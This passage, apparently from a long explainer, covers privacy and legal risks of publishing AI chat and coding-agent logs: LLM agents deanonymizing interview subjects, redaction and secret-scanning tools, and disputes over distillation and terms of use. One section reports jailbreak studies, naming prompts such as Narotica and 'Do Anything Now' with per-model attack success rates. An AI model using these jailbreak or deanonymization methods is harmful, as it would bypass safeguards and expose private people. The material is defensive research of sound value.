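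The reporter had agreed to the data collection, but the source had not, and European data protection law gives such third parties their own rights. When Brigham and colleagues reported the conversations, WildChat's maintainers removed them from the public version. Because the reporters had published what the chatbot wrote, anyone could connect the log to the agency with a text search, and hashing the IP address did not prevent this.

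### Finding the author of a transcript

Brigham and colleagues did much of this work by hand, but language models with web search can now do it automatically. The first tests used Anthropic Interviewer, a set of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic redacted some details and published the transcripts in December 2025.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a second searched the web for publications that fit the descriptions. The second model rated its confidence as very high for seven interviews, and Li confirmed six by comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A match with a thesis identifies the interviewee, though a joint paper may leave several candidates.

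Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that in another part of the study, the interviewer assured people that their answers would not be personally attributed to them. Anyone who relied on that assurance had agreed to publication in a weaker sense than Anthropic implied. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

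Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried a different agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and nine of the names seemed correct on a manual check. For a test with known answers, they used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the direct identifiers. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly. It would probably name a smaller share of users who are trying to stay anonymous, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not.

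Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the model named the same person in at least three of four runs. This rule removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that the model repeats across runs.

They therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three openly available models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. Counting only confident answers, the models on average identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's institution and research field together point to one person.

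Wen and Li also tested ways of editing the text to protect people. They used 143 interviews whose subject at least one model had already identified, and averaged the results over 12 model set-ups.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Subjects identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
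| Passages cut by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Presidio, which WildChat's makers also used, helped only a little. At least one model still identified the subject in 85% of the masked interviews. A job description combined with a project and a time span can be enough to identify someone, even without a name. Adding false details worked better but makes the data less accurate, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

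These percentages do not carry over to WildChat. The interviewer asked people about their work, which is ideal to search for, and the artificial interviews describe people with a public profile. A single question about a recipe contains almost nothing a model could search for. The risk seems greatest for WildChat's heavy users and for those who pasted in their own documents.

The risk of re-identification is also growing. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the subjects in the unedited interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. People who agreed to publication in 2023 could hardly have taken such tools into account.

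One response is to reword the logs before release. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released months of chats between ten people and an AI companion, with the participants' consent. They rewrote every message to change the wording but keep the meaning, and replaced names consistently. This prevents identification by a simple text search like the one that exposed the journalists, but a model that searches by meaning may still identify people, since the messages describe the events of their lives.

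### Jailbreaks as research material

Conversation logs also show how people try to get around an assistant's refusals, known as jailbreaking. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven jailbreak prompts that had spread on social media. The most frequent, Narotica, tells the model to play a character with no moral limits. It appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, and 62% of the replies set off a toxicity detector. More people (531) tried the better-known "Do Anything Now", but it succeeded only 16% of the time. These rates mostly concern sexual content, so they reveal little about whether the same prompts would produce instructions for a weapon.

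Zheng and colleagues made a test from the jailbreaks in their logs. They chose five of the strongest attempts against each of ten models, sent all 50 to several assistants, and counted the replies that OpenAI's detector flagged.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% |

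This partly fills a gap in the earlier work on Vicuna, which did not report such a rate. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, including its refusals, yet it complied with the prompts about twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It seems to have learned to refuse plain requests better than disguised ones. Fifty prompts are too few for precise comparisons, but the difference between the two models is large.

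The logs were also useful for building moderation filters. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Vicuna model on about 5,000 flagged messages, 1,000 ordinary ones and some ShareGPT conversations. They tested it mainly on harmful messages that OpenAI's filter had missed. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, close to GPT-4's 0.71. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled real messages from the Vicuna demo by hand to create a public test for such filters.

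Developers building a general assistant may want to leave out conversations in which a jailbreak worked. Zhao and colleagues included them when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on raw WildChat conversations. The model's answers averaged 6.35 out of 10 when graded by GPT-4, against 6.13 for Vicuna's, but the test measured answer quality, not whether the model refused harmful requests. The public version of WildChat-4.8M is safer to train on because it leaves out the toxic conversations. Researchers who study jailbreaks need the fuller version, which presumably contains most of the successful ones.

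## DataClaw and the dispute over who may reuse an assistant's output

WildChat's makers had to run a chatbot and pay for the model to get logs to publish. Programmers who use coding agents already have logs on their own computers and can publish them without a research team. In February 2026, publishing these logs became part of an older dispute over whether the company that runs an assistant can control how others use its replies.

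### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One network had more than 20,000 resold accounts running at once.

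MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on coding and tool use. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek made over 150,000, about 1% of the total. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

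A single request could look innocent, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The company noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts. A programmer who publishes a year of ordinary work does not produce this pattern.

Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to the use of false accounts. It also argued that models made this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The post reports no test of the three companies' models to support this prediction.

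Part of the prediction is almost certainly right, because some safeguards are separate from the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. Anthropic described them as "separate AI systems" in a passage that appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A model trained on Fable 5's replies cannot acquire a filter that runs alongside Fable 5. It could still learn to refuse requests, which later experiments test. The model would lack these filters whether the replies were obtained by fraud or donated by paying customers, unless its developer added some.

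Other companies and the US government took up Anthropic's complaint. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies had begun by 6 April to share information about distillation attempts that violate their terms. In a memo that month, the White House promised action against "industrial-scale campaigns" but distinguished them from the small-scale distillation that AI companies do routinely. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for tens of millions of exchanges. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* points out that Anthropic was alleging a breach of its terms of service, not anything definitively illegal.

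### A protest added to an export tool

DataClaw seems to have begun as an ordinary export tool. The description of its first version contains no protest and states that users who publish their Claude Code sessions could "help make future models better".

By 25 February, two days after Anthropic's post, the project's README had a new opening that called DataClaw "a performance art project". It accused Anthropic of building its models on the world's freely shared information and then "pulling up the ladder behind them". In the copy of the README on Vibed Lab's directory page for the tool, *peteromallet/dataclaw*, the words "dystopian data policies" link to Anthropic's post. So the developer, whose GitHub account is peteromallet, probably added the protest within two days of that post.

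The complaint does not quite fit the Anthropic post it links to, which concerned resellers and false accounts, because DataClaw's users have accounts of their own. The restriction on training was also not new. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a version of Anthropic's terms from May 2024 that already contained it. The complaint is stronger against those terms, because they also restrict customers who have deceived no one.

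Journalists also made the comparison with Anthropic's own conduct. Fortune (2026) set the accusation beside a lawsuit in which authors alleged that Anthropic had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled the suit for $1.5 billion. Before the settlement, the court had accepted that training on books was itself fair use, as the investment firm Variant notes in *License to Distill*. Anthropic could thus defend its right to train on other people's writing without permission while forbidding competitors to train on Claude's. The Next Web (2026) reported that, for the same reason, critics saw Fable 5's restrictions on distillation as protectionism.

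To use DataClaw, a user pastes instructions into a coding agent, which installs the tool and guides the user through the export. In the first version, one command exported and published every project the user had not excluded. A later version makes the agent ask which logs to include, show the user a full list of project folders, and save a local copy for review. The agent may publish only after the user explicitly agrees. The tool also tries to redact secrets and personal details.

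The first version of DataClaw left out tool results, on the mistaken assumption that Claude Code did not log them. Version 0.3.1 includes them and also accepts logs from four more agents. In the invented session about the broken sign-up page, the database query returned a customer's record, which the first version would have omitted and version 0.3.1 would publish unless the redaction caught it.

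DataClaw attracted attention quickly. Vibed Lab counted 2,046 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and SourcePulse's *dataclaw by peteromallet* counted 2,093 about three months after the project began. But starring a project does not mean that the person published anything. Another tool with a nearly identical description, codeclaw, had six releases on 25 and 26 February, according to piwheels' *codeclaw* (2026).

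Every DataClaw export carries the tag "dataclaw" on Hugging Face, and the README includes a few lines of code for merging several people's exports. The developer wrote that together the exports "may someday form" a growing dataset of real programming work.

### The case for a public collection

The developer Mario Zechner made the fullest appeal for such a dataset on 28 March 2026, writing on Twitter that software engineers were becoming "beholden to a handful of well funded corporations" whose friendliness might not last. He proposed a free public repository of real coding sessions so that small labs, startups and hobbyists would have "the same data the big folks currently gobble up from all of us".

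An agent session published on Traces (2026), a platform for sharing such sessions, reproduces Zechner's post. Someone working on the platform had asked a coding agent to fetch the post and say whether Traces was building what Zechner wanted. The agent enthusiastically said yes, and the user told it to publish their conversation.

Hugging Face made publishing easier on 7 April, when it announced in *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) that the Hub now accepted raw session files and had a new viewer for their messages and tool calls. The company's suggested uses included "building training data from real coding sessions".

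Zechner was right that the companies have an advantage. Every customer's session passes through the provider's systems, while outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish about those sessions. Interconnects mentions that Fable 5's release included required data-retention policies. A customer's address that appears in a session may therefore be on a company's servers even if the log is never published, although putting it in a public dataset would expose it much more.

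A public collection may not give small labs what they lack. Zechner wanted the community to be able to do what Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, had described in its post "Improving Composer through real-time RL". Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on feedback about its own attempts, which a company with live users can get by observing how they respond to its model. A dataset of old Claude sessions cannot give a small lab that feedback on its own model.

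MiniMax and Moonshot could also choose prompts that targeted a particular skill for the sessions they allegedly collected. Volunteers publish whatever they were working on, and many cannot publish work they did for an employer. Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that such a broad mix teaches any particular skill poorly. The open collection may therefore be more valuable for studying how people work with agents than for catching up with Claude.

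Large companies can download a public collection as easily as small ones can, so contributors have no say over who benefits. This does not undermine Zechner's argument, because he wanted to give others access rather than take it away from large companies.

### What the terms forbid

According to the DataClaw README, the resulting dataset "is yours to share", but the providers' terms complicate that claim. The table below uses Google's wording from May 2024 and Microsoft's from July 2024, both as quoted by Henderson and Lemley.

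| Provider | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Use the services "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services" |
| OpenAI | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Google, Gemini API | "Use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Microsoft Copilot | Use the services or their data "to create, train or improve" any other AI service |

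Meta's licence for Llama 2 similarly prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped this prohibition for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the beginning of a derivative model's name.

The difference in wording matters for shared logs because OpenAI's clause covers a customer's use of output anywhere, while the Anthropic and Google clauses cover use of the service. A person who downloads someone else's log does not use the service.

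The developer in the invented session used a coding agent to repair a sign-up page, which does not compete with Anthropic. None of the four clauses mentions publishing the session afterwards. Anthropic's terms also forbid helping another person use its services for a prohibited purpose, including training AI models, but someone who reads a log is not using the services. OpenAI forbids customers from extracting output automatically, though DataClaw reads files that the agent has already saved on the user's disk.

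An ordinary contributor therefore probably does not breach these terms. A provider's lawyer could reply that a person who publishes sessions explicitly as training data knowingly helps others build competing models. The reply would be stronger if the contributor had run the sessions to produce the data. Henderson and Lemley reach a similar view of contributors, noting that AI companies generally do not restrict sharing output, but that a user who acts in concert with a competitor may be liable.

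Someone who trains a model on the published data may never have agreed to any terms. But most AI developers presumably have a Claude or ChatGPT account and have therefore agreed to its terms. The question would then be whether their own contract covers output that another customer obtained. They would run a greater risk of breaching their contract if they had Claude Code write the training scripts for a competing model, because that would be using the service to develop a competitor, regardless of the training data.

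### Whether a court would enforce them

Even if someone clearly breached the terms, the provider might have a weak case. Henderson and Lemley concluded that, under US law, bans on using output to build competing models are among the terms courts are least likely to enforce.

Copyright, the natural basis for stopping people from copying text, protects human authorship, and the assistant's replies have no human author. Anthropic's terms also assign any rights that exist in the replies to the user. The model's weights are arguably a functional process, which copyright does not cover, and training on replies does not copy the weights anyway.

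The provider would then have to rely on its contract. But federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, including contract claims. Courts disagree about how broadly this preemption applies.

The lyrics website Genius sued Google, accusing it of displaying copies of Genius's transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copyright law displaced the claim. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, because the AI company also wants to control copies of text it does not own. In 2024 William Alsup, a judge in California, rejected claims by X (formerly Twitter) against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He wrote that X was trying to create its own "private copyright system".

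Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which held that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties to it. In such a court, Anthropic's clause could well survive preemption. A defendant could still argue that selling a service to everyone on condition that no one uses it to compete violates antitrust law. Variant doubts this would be easy to prove, because the defendant would have to show actual harm to competition in a market with several AI companies.

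Anthropic has itself argued for preemption. When Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. A federal court disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. Variant stresses that it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue the opposite as a plaintiff. But the ruling could also help Anthropic, because it shows that claims about how someone obtained data can survive preemption.

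Variant's analysis centres on the distinction between obtaining the data and training on it. Anthropic would have strong claims, under its account rules and possibly the federal anti-hacking law, against a company that returned under false names after a ban. Most of the companies Anthropic accuses of this are in China, where it could rarely collect on an American judgment. Its claims against a paying customer who shares sessions are much weaker. Variant invests in technology meant to make people less dependent on a few large companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Henderson and Lemley's earlier work supports most of it.

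The provider's contract is weakest against third parties because, as Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Someone who finds a dataset on Hugging Face has made no agreement with the provider about it. The provider might sue the contributor instead, but it would struggle to show how much money it lost because one programmer published some sessions.

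Henderson and Lemley found no AI company that had enforced such terms by the end of 2024 except by suspending accounts, and no provider appears to have sued anyone over distillation since then. The realistic penalty for a contributor is therefore losing access to the assistant.

The contributor's employer has a much better case than the provider. Employees wrote at least some of the source code in the invented session, so the employer probably owns copyright in it and could demand its removal. The employer may also have a confidentiality agreement with the contributor. DataClaw directs its protest at Anthropic, but a contributor who relies on it could get into more trouble with their employer than with Anthropic.

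Weak terms could also make harmful uses harder to prevent, because providers use the same contracts to forbid fraud, disinformation and other abuses. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce these rules because they concern conduct rather than copying, but they warn policymakers against relying on them and would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. Variant expects providers to respond by offering their newest models mainly to businesses under negotiated contracts, which are easier to enforce. That would leave fewer people free to publish their sessions.

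### The Fable 5 sessions

Volunteers had reason to hurry with Claude Fable 5, because customers lost access to it within days of its release. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), published on 13 June 2026, quotes Anthropic's announcement. The government had ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for every customer.

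Glint Research, a group that publishes on Hugging Face, compiled a dataset of the Fable 5 sessions it could get. No one outside the government and Anthropic could tell whether the model would return. The sessions varied. One opened with the single word "Hai", and another contained 266 tool calls. In several, the user asked Fable 5 to speed up the training of a small language model, which Anthropic's consumer terms might forbid if read broadly.

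The dataset, Fable-5-traces, had 4,665 rows, far fewer than the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. It was still popular, with about 38,200 downloads and 464 likes according to a list of similar datasets by owj0421 in *fable5*. Others published their own collections, including armand0e, whose *claude-fable-5-claude-code* had fewer than 1,000 rows and was openly tagged "distillation".

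Copies of Glint Research's dataset soon appeared under other names, and the group objected. On the page of one exact copy, CompactAI, in *Glint Research*, asked the uploader to delete it or credit the group. The message called the dataset "our AGPL-3.0 work", referring to a software licence that lets people share and modify a work if they keep modified versions under the same licence. CompactAI added that the group did not "feel like going through a DMCA at the moment", meaning a formal demand for removal under US copyright law.

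Such a demand would probably have had little legal force. A licence of this kind works only if the licensor owns copyright in the material. The group did not write Fable 5's replies, and the users' prompts belong to the users. A collection can have its own copyright if someone selected its contents creatively, but gathering every available session involves little creative selection. The group's request for credit was more modest than Anthropic's ban on competitors, but both the group and Anthropic were trying to set conditions on text they probably did not own.

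The same uncertainty applies to models trained on the data. Aglawe (2026), in *Parable Qwen3 8B Claude Fable 5*, describes a small model fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on Fable-5-traces and a set of GPT-5.5 sessions. Aglawe released the model under a permissive licence but warned that the terms of the companies behind the original assistants might apply to it, and told anyone planning to use it commercially to check. This leaves a difficult legal question to users, who are less likely to know how the data was made.

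Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The dataset had been made for a model that was no longer available, but the model returned after three weeks. Glint Research also set up a page, *Trace Intake*, to collect more sessions from six Claude models. Contributors drop a folder onto the page, and software sorts the sessions by comparing each one with the style of each model.

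## Four ways to screen a coding session before release

Contributors rely on software or other people to find passwords and personal details in their coding sessions before publication, because few could read a year of sessions themselves. Four projects have organised this screening differently.

DataClaw searches a user's sessions for text that looks like a secret and requires the user to confirm a review before it uploads anything. pi-share-hf publishes sessions from Pi, a coding agent made by Mario Zechner, and holds back a whole session if it fails any check. Trace Commons takes donations one session at a time, and a maintainer reads each one. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford collect sessions that developers have already put in public code repositories, rather than donations, and clean them before release.

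### Which sessions may enter

The developer in the invented session was repairing a sign-up page for an employer. If the company's code is private, Trace Commons excludes the session, because it accepts only work on public, openly licensed projects. Its donation tool first checks that the code is public. The instructions for pi-share-hf are also written for open-source projects, but the user chooses the folder. DataClaw has no such rule and lets users decide which projects to leave out. Excluding a private project protects the employer, the colleague and the customer without relying on software to recognise names or passwords.

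SWE-chat contains only public projects whose licences allow redistribution. Its sessions come from developers who use Entire, an open-source tool that logs coding sessions and links them to the resulting code so that developers can look up which prompts led to a change. Entire keeps the logs in the project's repository and uploads them with the code by default. Its documentation warns that if the repository is public, the logs are too.

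Baumann and colleagues had about 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories by 4 September 2026, roughly three times as many as in April. They write that the developers explicitly opted in, and the developers did choose to log their sessions and publish the logs. Stanford's ethics board judged the study exempt from its usual review. Consent is weaker in *AgentLogs*, whose sessions GitHub displays automatically. The user records in *AgentLogs* contain only a login name, ID number and account creation date, but the login name is enough to find a user's public profile.

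Still, a developer who wants a searchable project history has not necessarily agreed to supply a research dataset. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, whose developers presumably know best where the logs can end up. The licence check does not protect third parties, because a developer's right to license code does not extend to a customer's address.

Suppose the invented company's product is open source and the developer uses whichever tool each project requires. The code is public, but the agent also opened a settings file on the developer's computer and queried the company's live database. The session could now enter all four collections, but it still contains the password, the colleague's email address and the customer's details. The table shows the likely result for each collection.

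| | DataClaw | pi-share-hf | Trace Commons | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Removed if it fits a pattern | Removed if the user listed it; otherwise it may block the session | Removed if the software recognises it | Removed if either of two scans recognises it |
| Colleague's email address | Probably removed | Left to a reviewing model | Left to the donor and the maintainer | Probably published |
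| Customer's name, address and phone number | Published unless the user notices | Left to a reviewing model | Left to the donor and the maintainer | Probably published |

### The password

Many companies issue keys with a fixed beginning and length, which makes them easy to find. DataClaw has patterns for keys from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and other companies, and for private keys and database passwords. Entire's *Privacy and Redaction* lists similar credentials, which the tool removes before it writes a log. But a database password can be anything, so a pattern can recognise it only from the surrounding text. In a connection address, for example, the password is between the username and the server name.

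DataClaw also flags long strings in quotation marks that seem random. The standard measure of randomness is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum is over the distinct characters in the string, and p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits per character. The password "Summer2024" scores only 2.92, less than the ordinary word "subscription", which scores 3.25. A detector sensitive enough to flag that password would also flag a lot of normal text. Even machine-generated passwords are hard to detect if they are short, because a ten-character string cannot score more than 3.32. Settings files also often store values without quotation marks, and DataClaw's randomness test does not cover those values.

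According to its documentation, Entire misses short passwords. It also ignores common placeholders such as "changeme" to avoid false alarms, so a developer who kept "changeme" as a real password would publish it.

pi-share-hf takes the opposite approach. The user supplies a list of actual secrets, and the program removes every exact match, so it catches "Summer2024" as easily as a long key. The weakness is that the user has to know which secrets to list. By default, the program reads them from a personal start-up file in the user's home folder, but the invented password is in the project's settings file. The developer would have to add it by hand, and should delete the list afterwards, since it collects all those secrets in one place.

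pi-share-hf then runs TruffleHog, the scanner behind Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets*, which found live keys in published datasets. TruffleHog looks for anything resembling a credential and can test whether it still works. Any finding blocks the whole session, even if the test fails or gives no clear answer. This wastes some harmless sessions, but it makes sense because a session in which one secret escaped the first step may well contain others. Baumann and colleagues use the same scanner to delete credentials and keep the rest of the session, which preserves more data but relies on the scanner having found everything.

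Another tool for Pi, pi-share-redacted-gist, blanks everything the agent read from high-risk files, such as .env files and cloud credentials. Because it does not try to recognise the password, it would protect the invented one whatever it looked like, as long as the company kept its settings in such a file.

But users also paste secrets into their own messages, where blanking files does not help. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that 1,059 of 230,935 scanned sessions with a security agent contained at least one credential the user had pasted into a prompt. Most often, users had pasted lines in the format of a settings file. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions, so a program that missed even one copy would have left the token exposed.

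### The colleague and the customer

Many of DataClaw's privacy measures protect the contributor. It replaces the contributor's username with a hash, removes the home folder from file paths, and searches the export for the contributor's full name. Contributors who decline to give their name must state that they skipped this search.

The program also removes email addresses, probably including the colleague's in the invented session. But a list of code changes usually shows a name beside each address, and the colleague's name would stay unless the contributor added it to a list of words to remove. The contributor could do the same for the customer, but only after noticing that the customer was in the file. DataClaw's page describes its redaction as "NOT foolproof" and lists third parties' personal information as one of the gaps.

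Baumann and colleagues run Presidio over prompts and replies, as WildChat's makers did. But SWE-chat contains 2 million tool calls and only about 230,000 user prompts, so most personal details are likely to be in the tool results. If a database query returned a customer's name and the agent repeated it in its reply, Presidio would probably mask the name in the reply but leave it in the query result.

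Entire could catch the customer's details before they reached SWE-chat, but only if the developer had changed the settings. Its pattern-based search for personal information and a further check by a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model are both off by default. The model finds names and addresses that patterns miss, but developers who turn it on may not benefit, because it does not work with the storage format Entire now uses by default for new repositories.

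Entire does not redact images, so a screenshot of a customer list would reach a public repository intact. Baumann and colleagues leave out images attached to prompts. pi-share-hf keeps images by default but puts them in a folder for the user to review before uploading.

Of the automatic checks, the last step in pi-share-hf has the best chance of catching the customer's record. A language model reads a description of the project and the text of the session, then checks whether the session is about the project, is fit to publish, and still seems to contain sensitive data. The model can detect that a name, a street and a phone number in one row of a database describe a customer, even if no pattern exists for any of them.

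It could also make mistakes. Developers often fill test databases with invented customers, and a model may not be able to tell them from real ones. The README gives no figures for how often the model is right. The check also sends the session, with the customer's details still in it, to whichever AI provider the user has chosen. This may add little risk if the same provider ran the original session, but otherwise one more company receives the customer's address.

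Users can also write patterns for names and subjects they never want to publish, and pi-share-hf rejects any session that matches one. Patterns work much better for a known client or a secret project than for a customer whose record happened to appear in one query.

### What human review adds

Before uploading, DataClaw requires statements that the user searched for their full name or declined to, considered company names and private web addresses, and looked through 20 sessions from different parts of the export. The README includes suitable wording for each statement, so the user or their agent could paste it in without reading anything.

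Even an honest review of 20 sessions can easily miss a rare problem. Take a contributor with 400 sessions, four of which contain somebody's personal details. If the contributor picks 20 at random, the chance that none of the four is among them is

(380/400) × (379/399) × (378/398) × (377/397) ≈ 0.81

The review therefore has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. It is much more likely to catch something that appears in nearly every session, such as the employer's name.

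With Trace Commons, developers have less to read at a time. A developer runs the donation command after a session, while the work is still fresh. The software removes paths, usernames and secrets on the developer's own computer and shows what it removed. If the developer agrees, the session goes to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to accept. In the invented case, the developer would have to find what the software had missed, which is harder than checking what it had removed.

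A maintainer reading the session for the first time may spot an address that the developer has stopped noticing, but probably knows less about whether it belongs to a real person. Pull requests to a public dataset on Hugging Face are also normally visible to anyone, so other people could see private details in a donation before the maintainer rejects it.

It is unclear how far this method can scale. In mid-June 2026, the Hugging Face page of Trace Commons listed one member and the first few donated sessions. One person can read that many, but at ten minutes each, reading the 18,000 sessions in SWE-chat would take 3,000 hours.

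Careful review in one project also does little for a dataset that combines several. *SWE-Together* (2026), a set of test tasks for coding agents, draws on 2,228 sessions from 32 DataClaw datasets, 5,851 from SWE-chat, 784 from a company's payment software, and a collection of Pi sessions. *SWE-Together* turned only 109 of the 11,260 sessions into tasks. The selection was for work that could be reproduced and tested, which does not guarantee that a session is free of personal information.

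### How much pattern matching misses

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Federation over Harness*, searched for sensitive information in the raw sessions of agents doing everyday tasks such as summarising documents and writing code. They first used pattern matching, then had a language model look for anything the patterns had missed.

| Type of information | Found by patterns | Found only by the model | Patterns' share of all finds |
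|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and tokens | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Usernames, addresses, web links and similar details | 310 | 16 | 95% |
| File paths | 68 | 12 | 85% |

The patterns missed almost a quarter of the known secrets. Thirteen secrets are too few for a reliable rate, and the sessions came from benchmark tasks, not people's own work. The true miss rate could be higher, since both methods may have missed the same secrets. It could also be lower, since Yao and colleagues prompted the model to infer information as well as find it, and some of its answers may have been wrong. Even a much lower miss rate would leave a risk in a large collection, because one missed password is enough to cause a contributor problems.

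One explanation, from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), is that developers built secret detectors for source code, where a password is usually a piece of text in a predictable place. Agents also handle credentials in ordinary language. A user might tell the agent to log in with the office dog's name followed by the year the company opened. If both facts appear elsewhere in the session, a reader can work out the password, but pattern matching will not find it.

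Tests of redaction tools can hide this weakness. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, withdraws a perfect score from an earlier draft because the test sessions behind it contained no planted secrets. A token planted elsewhere in the test material had a form the scanner wasn't designed to detect. In the repaired test, the scanner removed all 14 planted credentials in each of ten runs. This is good evidence that the scanner works on the kinds of credentials it was designed for, but the test didn't cover details such as an office dog's name.

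### Hidden reasoning blocks

Detectors and contributors cannot read the encrypted reasoning in a session. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported recovering 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information from hidden reasoning blocks in public sessions.

Contributors should delete these blocks from any copy they plan to publish. Other people lose almost nothing, because encrypted text is useless for ordinary fine-tuning. Contributors should not assume that their software removes the blocks. A direct upload of the raw files to Hugging Face includes them. Entire's redaction deliberately skips fields named "signature", where Claude Code keeps its encrypted reasoning. The README for pi-share-hf describes no step that removes the blocks, and the model that reviews each session receives only a plain-text version. DataClaw can leave out the reasoning,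 but the user has to select that option.

Anyone who has already published sessions containing the blocks would be wise to replace the passwords and keys the agent used, even if none is visible in the text.

### Sharing lessons instead of sessions

Yao and colleagues propose keeping the sessions private and sharing only what the agents learned from them. In their system, several agents work on different users' tasks with shared instructions and tools. After each task, the agent writes a short reflection on what it did, what it observed, what might be useful again and how the task turned out. Its instructions forbid it to include the text of the task, the answer, credentials or private file paths.

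The agent uploads only this reflection. A central agent collects the reflections, merges similar ones and adds the useful advice to a shared library. It also revises the common instructions and tools, which all the agents then download for their next tasks.

For the invented session, the reflection might include advice for an agent to look for tables left over from an older version when sign-ups fail, and to ask before deleting one. There would be no mention of passwords, colleagues or customers. The advice to ask first would also be explicit, whereas it is easy to miss in the full session.

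Exchanging reflections was more private than uploading raw sessions, and it also improved the agents' work more. On a set of tasks the system had not learned from, agents working alone scored 56.6 out of 100 and agents with the shared advice and tools scored 78.4. When Yao and colleagues had the agents upload raw sessions instead, the score was only 61.3. The raw sessions from the tasks used for learning had contained more text than the central agent could process at once.

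Yao and colleagues also ran their two searches for sensitive information on the reflections and found nothing. They then had a model try to reconstruct each user's original request. Its attempts scored 54.7% for character similarity when it worked from raw sessions, 41.2% from reflections, and 45.7% from reflections together with the shared instructions and tools. Yao and colleagues find this reassuring because successful reconstructions in earlier work usually scored above 60%. But the raw sessions also scored below 60%, and they contained passwords, so a score below 60% is poor evidence that something is safe to share. The drop from 54.7% to 41.2% is better evidence that reflections reveal less than raw sessions, although they still reveal something about the task.

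The agents wrote these reflections about benchmark tasks, and an agent working with a company's customers might reveal more private information. A contributor could reduce this risk by reading the reflections, which is far more realistic than reading sessions that often contain dozens of tool calls. Yao and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the method protects privacy in general, and they left malicious reflections for later work.

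Reflections can improve an existing agent's instructions, but they cannot replace sessions for a small lab that wants to fine-tune its own coding model. They leave out the commands, results and corrections the lab would need.

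## The 2026 scan of Hugging Face for live credentials

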